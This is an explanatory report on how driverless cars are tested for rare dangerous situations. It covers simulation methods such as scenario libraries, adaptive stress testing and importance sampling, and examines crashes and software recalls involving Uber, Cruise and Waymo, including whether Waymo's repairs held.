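A scenario library is a collection of driving situations that a developer can vary and reuse. An entry might describe a car pulling out from a side road, with adjustable values for its speed, its distance and the width of the road. Waymo's library for collision avoidance contains thousands of situations in which the car has to brake or steer urgently. The company takes them from crash records, recordings of ordinary driving and its own road tests. It compares each software version's results with those of earlier versions and with a model of an attentive human driver (Waymo, 2022).

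In *Collision Avoidance Testing*, Kusano, Beatty and colleagues acknowledge that the number of hazardous scenarios is potentially infinite, so no test library can be complete. The share of scenarios a car passes also doesn't measure how often it would fail on the road. Suppose a car fails 5 of 5,000 scenarios. If those five come up once in a billion miles, the failures hardly matter, but if they come up every week, the car is unfit for the road. Once the developer fixes all five, the car gets a perfect score, even though it might still fail in situations outside the library.

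### Fatal crashes in Chandler

Waymo's best-known test of this kind used real fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, where it runs a driverless service. In *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021) identified 107 fatal crashes there between 2008 and 2017 and simulated 72 of them. Waymo's *Replaying real life* (2021) explains that the company left out crashes its cars would not face, such as those outside their operating domain, which excluded roads with speed limits above 45 miles an hour.

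An outside engineering firm reconstructed each vehicle's movements from police reports, photographs and other records. Its staff did not know who wanted the reconstructions or why. Waymo then ran the simulations itself using its February 2021 software, replacing one human driver at a time. It timed each encounter so that the two vehicles would still collide if neither took evasive action, and started its own car with the other vehicle out of sensor range. The other driver never reacted, which generally made the test harder, because real drivers often brake before a crash.

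| Driver whom Waymo's software replaced | Simulations | Crash avoided | Crash less severe | No real change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one whose unexpected move began the crash | 52 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| The one who had to respond | 39 | 32 | 4 | 3 |

The counts in the lower row follow from the published percentages. In all three unchanged crashes, another vehicle hit Waymo's car from behind.

The perfect score in the upper row is less impressive than it looks. Police had recorded many of the original drivers as impaired. Software is never impaired in this way, and if it also keeps to the speed limit and stops at red lights, it will not start most of the crashes that such drivers start. The comparison also included only human drivers who had been in a fatal crash.

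Waymo therefore built a tougher benchmark called NIEON, which models an unimpaired driver whose eyes are on the conflict. Nobody drives that attentively all the time. Waymo compared NIEON with its own software in the 16 simulated encounters that had required an emergency manoeuvre. NIEON started from the speed and position that the software had chosen, so that only the emergency response differed. The software prevented 12 of the 16 crashes, only two more than NIEON. It reduced the risk of serious injury by 93 percent and NIEON reduced it by 84 percent, so less than half as much risk remained with the software.

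Claims Journal's *Alphabet’s Waymo Says Its Tech Would Avoid Fatal Human Crashes* (2021) noted that the original study was not an independent assessment. Waymo supplied everything apart from the reconstructions, including the driving software, the simulator and later the benchmark. Scanlon and colleagues state that crashes among human drivers may not represent the crashes a large driverless fleet would have. For example, people seldom mistake a construction worker's hand-held stop sign for a fixed one, so a set of human crashes is unlikely to include that mistake. The police records also listed dry roads for all the simulated crashes.

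### Letting an algorithm look for crashes

In adaptive stress testing, a learning algorithm controls the rest of the simulated scene, such as other cars' movements or errors in the tested car's sensors. The algorithm receives a reward if the tested car crashes and a penalty for making events too improbable. After many runs, it has learned which fairly likely sequences of events lead to a crash.

Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, set up a simpler version of this search, without the penalty. Their neural network controlled the eight vehicles nearest the tested car. Every tenth of a second, it could choose one of 33 actions for each vehicle, which makes 1.4 trillion combinations per step. The network earned 20 points for a crash and nothing otherwise.

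Ordinary training failed because almost none of the data concerned danger, a problem known as the curse of rarity. The researchers then discarded every moment without danger, 99.3 percent of the time steps, and joined the rest. The same kind of network now learned to cause crashes. In one, the tested car swerved to avoid a vehicle cutting in and hit another alongside it. In another run, three vehicles boxed it in. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) addresses a similar problem by guiding the learner with a risk field, which provides frequent signals about safety instead of a rare one at impact.

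A search can find failures in scenarios that no engineer wrote into a library. But it doesn't measure how often those failures would happen, and some of the crashes it finds may be unavoidable for any driver. An unsuccessful search doesn't prove much either, since the algorithm may have missed the scenarios that cause failures.

### Importance sampling, with the sums

Importance sampling does produce a failure rate. The developer begins with a traffic model, *P*, which gives the probability of every set of conditions in ordinary driving. The next step is to choose another distribution, *Q*, in which dangerous conditions come up more often, and to run the simulations from *Q*. Each failure then gets a weight, *P(x)/Q(x)*, which corrects for how much more often its conditions *x* came up than they would have in ordinary traffic. The estimated failure probability is the sum of the weights divided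 by the number of runs:

p̂ = (1/N) Σ P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ), adding up only the runs that failed

Suppose the true failure probability is one in a million per run, and the developer wants to know it to within 10 percent (one standard error). In plain simulation the relative error is about 1/√(Np), so the developer needs

N = 1/(0.000001 × 0.1²) = 100 million runs

These would include about 100 failures. Now suppose the developer finds a *Q* under which 10 percent of runs fail, each with a weight of 1/100,000. The estimate still comes out at 0.1 × 1/100,000, or one in a million. The relative error is now √(0.9/(0.1 × N)), so 10 percent accuracy takes

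N = 0.9/(0.1 × 0.1²) = 900 runs

About 90 of these would fail. The developer has saved more than 99.999 percent of the work without changing the answer.

Real savings are smaller because the example assumes that every failure has the same weight. To make the weights equal, the developer would already have to know exactly which conditions cause failures and the total probability of failure, which is what the simulation is meant to determine. In practice, developers use an algorithm to search for a good *Q*, and that search also requires simulation runs.

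### From a simulated highway to a test track

O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, tried this on a simulated two-kilometre stretch of Interstate 80 in California. Five vehicles, driven by models of human drivers learned from traffic videos, surrounded the tested car. The program ran a batch of simulations, picked out the most dangerous 1 percent, shifted the starting positions, speeds and driving styles towards those, and repeated the process. In the resulting simulations, the other vehicles boxed in the tested car, and those behind it drove 20 percent faster. There were also many sideswipes, partly because the researchers measured the time to a collision from the centre of the car.

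Dangerous events came up 2 to 20 times as often in accelerated simulation as in plain simulation. For the rarest event in one experiment, 100,000 accelerated runs gave an estimate of 20 per million with a standard error of 9, compared with 14 for the same number of plain runs. However, the program had already used another 500,000 runs to learn where to look for dangerous events. For that single estimate, 600,000 plain runs would have been more precise, with a standard error of 5 or 6. The method did better with a second, camera-based driving program, which needed only 20,000 learning runs.

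Five years later, Feng and colleagues reported far larger gains. In their method, the surrounding vehicles drive normally most of the time, and a neural network controls when one of them does something dangerous. The table shows how many tests they needed to measure the crash rate to within 30 percent.

| Test | Plain tests | Accelerated tests | Times fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane highway, 400 metres, simulated | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
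| Three-lane highway, 25 km, simulated | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| German roundabout, simulated | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Highway test track, real car | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| Urban test track, real car | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

On the tracks, a real Lincoln running open-source driving software responded to computer-generated traffic. Those savings are calculated, since nobody drove the 25 million and 21 million plain tests.

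The first row shows how much unequal weights increase the number of tests needed. The tested car crashed in about 1 of every 310 accelerated tests, compared with 1 of every 6.3 million plain ones, so the average weight of a crash was about 1/20,000. If every crash had had that weight, about 9,400 tests would have been enough, instead of the 91,000 it took.

Weights vary more as scenes get longer and busier, because a run's weight is the product of the weights of all the altered choices in it. Suppose each altered choice multiplies the weight by 0.9 or 1.1, with equal chances. After 100 choices the variance of the weight is 1.7, but after 1,000 it is about 21,000, and a few runs with enormous weights determine the result. Liu and Feng write that this growth is why most earlier methods handled only short scenes with few moving objects. Feng and colleagues limit the problem by altering only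 a few moments in each run.

### A wrong answer with a small margin of error

Importance sampling can also fail without warning. Suppose the car in the worked example has a second type of failure, just as likely as the first, and the developer's *Q* leaves it at its natural frequency of one in a million. The true failure probability is now two in a million. In 900 runs the developer has less than a 0.1 percent chance of seeing the second type, so the estimate will almost certainly be about one in a million, with an apparent error of 10 percent. The method is still correct on average over many studies, but only because about one study in 1,100 would include a failure of the second type and produce an estimate more than 500 times too high.

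Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, warn that standard diagnostic checks may not reveal this kind of underestimate. They propose estimating an upper limit on the probability of failure instead of its exact value. They train a neural network to define a region containing all the conditions that cause failures, deliberately make that region too large, and then estimate the probability that conditions fall anywhere inside it. If the network is poor, the limit is too pessimistic but still valid.

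The guarantee that no failure lies outside the boundary depends on a geometric assumption, roughly that making any condition more dangerous never turns a crash into a safe outcome. Traffic doesn't always work like that. A car that runs a red light at 40 miles an hour may hit the tested car, but at 60 it may already have cleared the junction.

DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships and industrial systems, describes a 2026 method with a similar aim in *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*. The method comes from a paper by Dietrich and colleagues. A statistical model first learns where safe behaviour turns into failure. The developer then draws some tests from the dangerous region and the rest from ordinary conditions, and calculates an upper limit on the failure probability at a chosen confidence level, such as 99.9 percent. If half the tests come from ordinary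 conditions, no test result can have a weight above 2, so a few freak runs can't dominate the estimate. In trials on a simulated cruise control system and a small drone, the method gave tighter limits than plain sampling. Both systems are far simpler than a driverless car in a city.

Limits of this kind account for sampling error but not for errors in the traffic model. If drivers cut in three times as often as the model assumes, every crash that begins with a cut-in gets a third of the weight it should. The estimate for those crashes will then also be a third of what it should be, whether it comes from 900 runs or 900 million.

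### What nobody put in the simulator

The most serious objection to simulation is that it cannot measure dangers missing from the traffic model. A missing kind of situation has zero probability in the simulator, so the formula's reweighting cannot recover it. Faster sampling therefore improves the measurement only of dangers in the model, and those left out probably include many unsafe surprises.

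Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their study deals mainly with two of the six layers in a scheme they cite for describing driving scenarios. It covers moving objects and the shape of the road, but largely leaves out road signs and rules, temporary changes such as roadworks, weather and light, and digital information. Michigan Engineering's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023) reports a saving of 99.99 percent of test miles, but this figure applies only to crashes that the modelled traffic could cause. It doesn't measure how the car would cope with a flooded underpass or a police officer directing traffic.

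A simulator can produce combinations that its makers never imagined. For example, nobody at Michigan scripted the simulated crash in which three vehicles box in the tested car. Many edge cases are unfamiliar arrangements of familiar things, so a simulator with enough of the right things in it could find a good number of them before cars encounter them on the road. O'Kelly and colleagues add that a search using an inaccurate traffic model can still find dangerous scenarios, although its probability estimates will be wrong. Developers can also expand what the simulator contains. Waymo considers every collision it observes, on the road or in crash databases, for its scenario library.

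This reply is convincing for traffic, which can be simulated as vehicles with positions and speeds, but weaker for perception and for situations where the car must interpret what something means. A simulated person in a yellow coat tests the car's perception only if somebody has included yellow coats in the simulation and the image is realistic enough for the network.

Generative world models may help here. These neural networks learn from recordings to generate what a car's sensors would receive next, including in scenes that nobody filmed. Mobileye's video generator, Genario, has a similar purpose. Such tools greatly widen the range of scenes a developer can test. But generating a scene with a fallen motorcyclist in snow doesn't show how likely a car is to meet one, so the test can reveal a fault but doesn't help estimate the failure rate. Generated scenes are also likely to be least reliable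 for rare situations, because those have the fewest recordings to learn from.

### Checking the simulator against the road

There is little public evidence on how closely simulated failure rates match real ones. Feng and colleagues show that their accelerated tests agree with plain ones, including on the types and severity of crashes. But both kinds of test were simulations using the same traffic model, so the agreement confirms the weighting, not the model. The researchers argue that the model represents the real world because they built it entirely from recorded driving. Liu and Feng, who worked on that study, had written in 2022 that models of road users' behaviour were still far from accurate enough, and that the models' errors make simulated results differ from real ones.

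The Chandler study can be roughly checked against Waymo's road record, which now covers hundreds of millions of miles without anyone at the wheel. In the simulations, the only crashes the car could do nothing about were those in which another vehicle hit it from behind. On the road, as described earlier, Waymo's improvement on the human benchmark was much smaller for rear-end injury crashes than for those at intersections. So the simulations were right about which crashes would be hardest to prevent. This is some evidence in their favour, but it doesn't test the percentages and covers only kinds of crash that human drivers already had.

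A developer could do much better with its own data. It could have the simulator predict how often the fleet will brake hard, come within a second of a collision or scrape a bumper next month, and compare the predictions with what happens. These events are common enough to expose a poor traffic model quickly. Good agreement would make the simulator's estimates of severe crashes more believable without confirming them, because severe crashes may begin in situations that the fleet doesn't meet in an ordinary month.

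### Simulated evidence in a safety case

Regulators have long tested cars with fixed lists of manoeuvres. O'Kelly and colleagues think this has worked for airbags and seat belts but works less well for complex software. A developer can tune software to a known list, on purpose or by accident. Scanlon and colleagues warn that this could also happen with their set of 72 crashes, which is one reason Waymo also uses a much larger library.

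The international standard ISO 34502 sets out a broader framework for evaluating automated driving through scenarios. Some rules also specify the human driver to whom the car is compared. The 2021 United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping, for example, uses models with a fixed response time. Scanlon and colleagues object that people respond faster or slower depending on how a conflict develops, so a fixed time may be too lenient in some scenarios and too strict in others. Waymo's NIEON varies the response time with the situation, but a regulator that adopted it would be using a benchmark designed by one of the companies it regulates.

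UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, instead requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The standard does not require a set number of road miles or simulated runs. A simulated failure rate can support one claim in the argument if the developer also defends the traffic model and lists what it omits. DNV similarly says that its upper limits hold only under stated assumptions that others can examine and challenge.

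An assessor could then give a good simulator full credit for the dangers it models and still need road evidence for the dangers it omits. To prove by driving alone that the omitted dangers kill less often than human drivers do, the developer would have to drive as many miles without a death from any of them as RAND's formula requires for the whole car.

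## What kinds of rare situation have defeated driverless cars?

Crash investigations and recall filings describe some of the dangers that developers overlooked or underestimated. Some cases involved an unusual road user, an unusual chain of events, or familiar objects in an unusual arrangement. In others, a person's directions overrode the normal rules of the road. Some of these situations, including the one behind the best-known failure, were not rare on the road but had featured little in the system's preparation.

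### An unusual road user

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. A safety driver sat behind the wheel, so the car was not driverless.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates major crashes, reconstructed the last seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at about 44 miles an hour and was about 350 feet away, with ample room to stop. The software kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle. Each time, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was moving steadily across the road. It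 predicted that a vehicle or a bicycle would continue along its lane and that an unknown object would stay where it was. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside crosswalks.

The software predicted a collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed a one-second pause before hard braking, to avoid reacting to false alarms, and had switched off the emergency braking that Volvo builds into the car. The car hit Herzberg at about 39 miles an hour. The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to watch the road, because a phone had distracted her throughout the trip. It also blamed Uber's weak risk assessment and poor supervision of its drivers.

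People cross roads outside crosswalks every day, some of them pushing bicycles, so Herzberg was an unusual road user only for the software. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Uber relied on its safety driver to handle the emergencies that the software could not, although people who watch a car drive well for hours tend to stop watching closely.

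### An unusual chain of events

On the evening of 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of an empty robotaxi in the next lane. The robotaxi, which belonged to the General Motors-owned company Cruise, braked hard but hit her too and stopped. It then pulled towards the side of the road with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to about 7 miles an hour. She survived with serious injuries.

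Cruise recalled its software the following month, explaining that the system had misclassified the collision as a side impact. After a minor side impact, moving out of traffic is usually a sensible way to reach a minimal risk condition, but here it caused further injury.

This sequence is rare on the road, although its parts are not. Drivers hit pedestrians, and cars pull over after minor crashes. A developer could thoroughly test a car's response to each event without ever testing the events in this order.

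A human driver might well have hit the woman too, since she landed in front of the car with very little warning, but staying stopped afterwards is much easier than avoiding her. Exponent, an engineering firm that reviewed the crash for Cruise, concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and checked before driving on. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash and accused the company of misrepresenting the safety of its cars. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business at the end of 2024.

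### Familiar objects in an unusual arrangement

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was driving along the turn lane in the middle of the road, pulling a pickup truck backwards. The pickup stuck out at an angle into the lane on the right, where a Waymo car came up behind it. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), the wheels at the trailing end of the pickup were at a sharp steering angle, so the pickup kept pointing one way while travelling another. The software predicted its path wrongly, and the front left of the Waymo car hit it. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup.

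One of the cars was travelling at 35 miles an hour, according to Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, a copy of a crash report that companies must send to the regulator. But the pickup was moving in the same direction, so the impacts were gentle. Waymo says that neither car was carrying passengers and that the collisions caused minor damage and no injuries.

Waymo called the chance of meeting such a combination of vehicles exceptionally low. That is surely true of a pickup facing backwards, at an angle, with its wheels turned, on a tow truck in the wrong lane. But the same event could be described as a towed vehicle that doesn't follow neatly behind the tow truck, which is less obviously rare. Almost any failure becomes rare if it is described in enough detail, and a company has an incentive to describe its failures that way.

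Any Waymo car with the same software that came up behind the pickup was liable to make the same mistake. A human driver who had never seen anything like this would still understand that a towed vehicle goes where the tow truck goes, and would probably stay back.

Waymo's next recall involved one of the most ordinary objects on any street. On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo car was pulling over at low speed in a Phoenix alley when it drove into a wooden utility pole. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), Waymo lists four conditions that had to coincide:

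- The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard edge between it and the surface the car could drive on.
- The software had given the pole a low "damage score", presumably an estimate of how much harm hitting it would do.
- The pole was in the car's intended path.
- There was nothing else near the pole that the car would have avoided.

Suppose that each of the four conditions held for one pole in a hundred, independently of the others. All four would then coincide at one pole in 100 million. A fleet that passed 30 poles a mile would pass that many in 3.3 million miles, which Waymo drives in less than a week at its mid-2026 pace. These numbers are invented, and the real conditions are probably not independent. For example, poles in alleys may well stand in the roadway with nothing else around them, which would make the coincidence more common than in this calculation.

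So the situation was rare only because of a combination of conditions in Waymo's own maps and software. An attentive human driver could easily have avoided the pole. Waymo changed how the software responds to poles and added the missing edges to the map. The whole fleet had both changes by 6 June, 16 days after the collision.

Collisions with gates and chains took far longer to address. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers 16 collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers between December 2022 and December 2024, none of which injured anyone. Waymo attributes them partly to how the system detected the barriers and partly to how it responded to them. The company says it had already identified the problem and was working on it when NHTSA opened its investigation in May 2024. The release that Waymo treats as the remedy came in November 2024, 23 months after the first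 of these collisions. Waymo claims that this release made such collisions much less likely, but does not claim that it ended them.

Gates are common at car parks, private roads and housing developments, so any robotaxi service will encounter them regularly. People rarely drive into a closed gate in daylight. Of the objects in these three recalls, a thin chain across a driveway at dusk is the one a human driver would also be most likely to hit.

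### A person whose directions override the rules

An officer directing traffic can override the traffic lights. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* summarises the account of one such case in Waymo's recall filing. On 8 May 2026, officers were directing traffic by hand at an intersection when one of them signalled a Waymo car to stop. The car stopped, but passing cross traffic then briefly blocked its view of the officer. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction. Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November and filed the recall on 19 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

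A crash report republished as Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) probably describes the same collision, although the copy omits the exact day. It places the crash in Austin, Texas, at about ten in the morning. An officer had directed the other car into the intersection. The Waymo car, travelling at 8 miles an hour, slowed to give way, but the two cars collided and both needed towing. Waymo reported no injuries. It also recorded the crash as within the car's ODD, so the car was supposed to be able to handle an intersection under police control.

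Most drivers only occasionally meet an officer directing traffic, after a power cut or near a big event, but a fleet of thousands of cars must meet one often. Waymo's software failed when the car lost sight of the officer, which is close to routine in this situation because an officer standing in a busy intersection will sooner or later be hidden by a passing van or bus.

A human driver told to wait by an officer easily understands that the instruction still holds when a bus drives between them and hides the officer. Programming a car to do the same is harder because the car must also detect when the instruction no longer applies. If the officer gets into a patrol car and leaves, a car that keeps waiting will block the road.

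Closed lanes pose a related problem, because cones and signs also cancel the usual rules. Rolling roadblocks, in which police cars weave slowly across a freeway to hold back traffic, are another example. A Waymo car in California tried to drive past one. Hogan writes in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that his own first roadblock confused him, but he could guess what the police wanted, so he slowed down and stayed behind them. He asks what a robotaxi should do if the person waving it through a red light isn't a police officer, or if police direct it onto a freeway where it isn't allowed to drive. Hogan expects companies to solve such problems as they come up, but Koopman doubted that this method would ever be enough.

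### Waymo's recalls to date

Waymo has filed at least eight safety recalls for its driverless cars.

| Date filed | Trigger | Vehicles | What made it rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 February 2024 | Pickup towed backwards at an angle | 444 | Arrangement of familiar objects |
| 10 June 2024 | Utility pole in an alley | 672 | Arrangement of familiar objects |
| 12 May 2025 | Gates and chains | 1,212 | Arrangement of familiar objects |
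| 10 December 2025 | Stopped school buses | 3,067 | Not rare on the road |
| 6 May 2026 | Flooded higher-speed roads | 3,791 | Unusual state of the road |
| 12 June 2026 | Freeway construction zones | 3,871 | Human direction, through cones and signs |
| 19 November 2026 | Closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | Human direction, through cones and signs |
| 19 November 2026 | Officers directing traffic | 4,488 | Human direction, in person |

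The vehicle counts for the first six recalls come from Waymo's filings with NHTSA. The filings not already mentioned are NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) on school buses, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) on flooded roads and *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) on construction zones. Waymo amended the construction-zone filing in July, but NHTSA's letter of acknowledgement, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), dates the original to 12 June.

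The vehicle counts for the November recalls come from press reports, which differ. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, and AutoSpies both give 4,488 vehicles for each recall. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* cites a report that gave 3,871. The June filing gives the same number, so a journalist may have copied it from there.

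Recall totals rose tenfold in under three years, mainly because the fleet grew. Each total includes every car with the affected software, even if only one of them hit anything, so a recall of 4,488 cars does not mean the problem was ten times as serious as in a recall of 444. Waymo owns all the cars, and in each of the eight cases it had changed the software or restricted where the cars drove before it filed the recall, so none had to go to a workshop.

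School buses fit none of the four kinds of rare situation. They stop on American streets every school day, and Waymo's cars began setting off too early around them only after a software update changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. Flooded roads need a fifth kind, because the road surface was unusual.

Waymo's first three recalls involved objects, while three of the four in 2026 involved directions from people. Eight recalls are too few to show why this changed. Better perception might explain it, and so might the company's expansion onto freeways, where a car that enters a closed lane can reach a road crew at high speed.

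The variety of the recalls is weak evidence of a heavy tail. A company generally files a new recall when it finds a new fault, so the list would look varied even if the cars had only a few dozen kinds of fault left and the same ones kept recurring.

### What a list of failures leaves out

A list like this includes only failures that somebody noticed and reported. A car that misreads an officer and crosses an empty intersection leaves no damage and possibly no witness. The earliest known event behind the school bus recall drew no police citation, and Waymo found it through its own monitoring. The regulator's information can also be incomplete. When NHTSA wrote to Waymo about gates and chains on 23 May 2024, it cited seven collisions. Waymo later told it about nine more, the earliest of which happened almost three months before the letter.

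Some reports also omit what made the situation difficult. The Austin crash report mentions that officers were directing traffic and that the Waymo car stopped, but not that an officer had told it to stop or that it had lost sight of the officer. Somebody sorting crash reports by cause could easily have classified this crash as a misjudged gap in traffic. If this crash led to the recall, the explanation became public only six months later.

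Other failures never lead to a recall. During a power cut in San Francisco, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more, unable to proceed without outside help, according to a filing published by the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC). None of the eight recalls concerns that event.

The list also leaves out every rare situation that the cars handled well, so it can't be used to calculate a failure rate. Waymo's cars hit 16 barriers in two years, but the recall filing doesn't give the number they encountered. The failure rate would be one in a thousand if they encountered 16,000 barriers, and one in a million if they encountered 16 million.

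The list also biases the comparison with human drivers, because it includes only cases in which a driverless car failed. An attentive person would have coped with nearly all of them, but nobody files a recall when a driverless car avoids a crash that a person would have had. Waymo's Chandler simulations had the opposite bias, because human drivers had failed in every one of those crashes.

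## Do repairs hold after a rare failure has been found?

A company can tell whether a repair works only when its cars meet the same situation again. Waymo's cars often meet stopped school buses and freeway roadworks, so its repairs for both were soon tested. Neither repair held at first. The cars again passed stopped school buses after the recall of December 2025, and again entered closed freeway lanes after the recall of June 2026.

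### School buses

All 50 American states require drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. The recall concerned a fault in which Waymo's cars stopped or began to stop, then set off again too soon. According to Waymo's filing with NHTSA, the software has features to keep the car from holding up priority vehicles, such as buses. A release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way, and drove on to clear the road.

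Waymo dates the first known case to 22 September. Its engineers found the cause in October while analysing a rise in such events. On 30 October the company decided to send out a correction before the next regular release, and the correction reached the whole fleet between 5 and 17 November. Waymo linked no collisions to the fault, but it did link 12 traffic citations, all from 25 September to 14 November.

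The school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 violations by Waymo cars in the first months of the school year. In one, a car passed a school bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). Five of the 19 came after Waymo wrote to reassure the district on 5 November, according to a letter from the district quoted in School Bus Fleet. Some cars may still have been running the old software, so those five don't prove that the repair failed. The twentieth violation is better evidence that it did, because the citation came after Waymo had said the problem was fixed, a district spokesman told CBS News (*Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software*).

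The district asked Waymo to stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. In Wilkins's *Waymo’s Software Patch to Not Run Down Children Getting Off School Buses*, the district's police chief says Waymo declined because it disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk. Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, said in KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025) that the update had made the cars better than human drivers around school buses. Waymo's Safety Board had looked at how often people illegally pass school buses, but the recall filing gives no rate for people or for Waymo's cars.

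More violations followed in January 2026, including one on the 12th in which a remote assistant wrongly told the car that the bus's signals were not active, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five human drivers passed the same bus, which gives some support to Waymo's view that human drivers are a poor standard here. In March, WIRED reported that a school district had tried to help train Waymo's cars to stop for buses, without success.

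On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether an earlier recall fixed the fault, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. NHTSA had found that most of the school bus incidents it knew about happened after Waymo finished the repair on 17 November 2025, but it keeps the total confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

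That majority could be compatible with a repair that helped a good deal. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks. NHTSA said Waymo's fleet drove 2 million miles a week in 2025, and at that rate the cars drove about 18 million miles in that time. If they had 20 incidents in those 18 million miles and 21 in the next 100 million, most of the incidents would have come after the repair, even though the rate per mile had fallen by 81 percent. If the cars had instead driven equal distances before and after the repair, the same counts would mean that it achieved nothing. Without the totals and the dates, nobody outside NHTSA and Waymo can tell which case is closer to the truth.

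Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. In autumn 2025 the fault led to 12 citations in about seven weeks. At that rate, the cars would have received more than 30 in the roughly 20 school weeks between the start of April and early November. A violation leads to a citation only if somebody records it and acts on it, and the first known case in 2025 led to none. But unless school districts have largely stopped reporting violations, the cars must now illegally pass far fewer buses than they did. Something Waymo changed after the original repair probably worked.

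### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. The spring and summer dates below come from its amended recall filing with NHTSA, and the autumn counts from the later filing, as AutoSpies and Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) report it.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones |
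| From 20 April | Waymo reviewed the events and restricted freeway driving until it had measures in place to deal with closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction |
| 19 May | Waymo restricted freeway driving again |
| 12 June | Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles |
| 16 to 29 June | New software reached the fleet, and freeway driving began to resume on 25 June |
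| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more incidents in closed lanes |
| 6 November | Waymo narrowed its operations to keep cars away from freeway closures |
| 9 November | Three more incidents |
| 11 November | California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways |
| 19 November | Waymo recalled 4,488 vehicles |

Waymo tried three times to stop its cars from entering closed lanes, in April, in June and on 6 November, but cars entered them again after each attempt. The first fix, which dealt mainly with how Waymo kept track of closures and responded to them, lasted less than a month.

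In the June filing, Waymo says the software put avoiding other freeway hazards ahead of staying out of the work zone, failed to recognise the work zone, or both. In the first case, a car might detect the cones and still steer between them to avoid what it treats as a greater danger, perhaps a slow truck ahead. A car that doesn't recognise the work zone has no reason to slow down. Elliot Slade, who was riding through a Bay Area work zone with his fiancée in May, said their car sped up as police followed it. In CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, he describes construction signs, flashing lights and merging lanes, and says he thought they were going to die.

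The June software addressed both causes. It improved the recognition of work zones and gave them a higher priority relative to other hazards. It also slowed the car whenever the car detected that it might be in a work zone, which should limit the harm if it recognizes the zone late. Waymo added better warning of planned closures and more ways for remote assistants to help. The November recall covers Waymo's newer sixth-generation system as well as the fifth-generation cars recalled in June.

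California's DMV called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" in the order it made public on 17 November. The DMV noted that the latest incidents came despite an earlier restriction and the corrections Waymo had made after May. The ban will last until Waymo shows that its corrections work, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo then also suspended driverless freeway trips in its other markets, where the DMV has no authority. It continues to test on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. Waymo was still developing a remedy when it filed the November recall.

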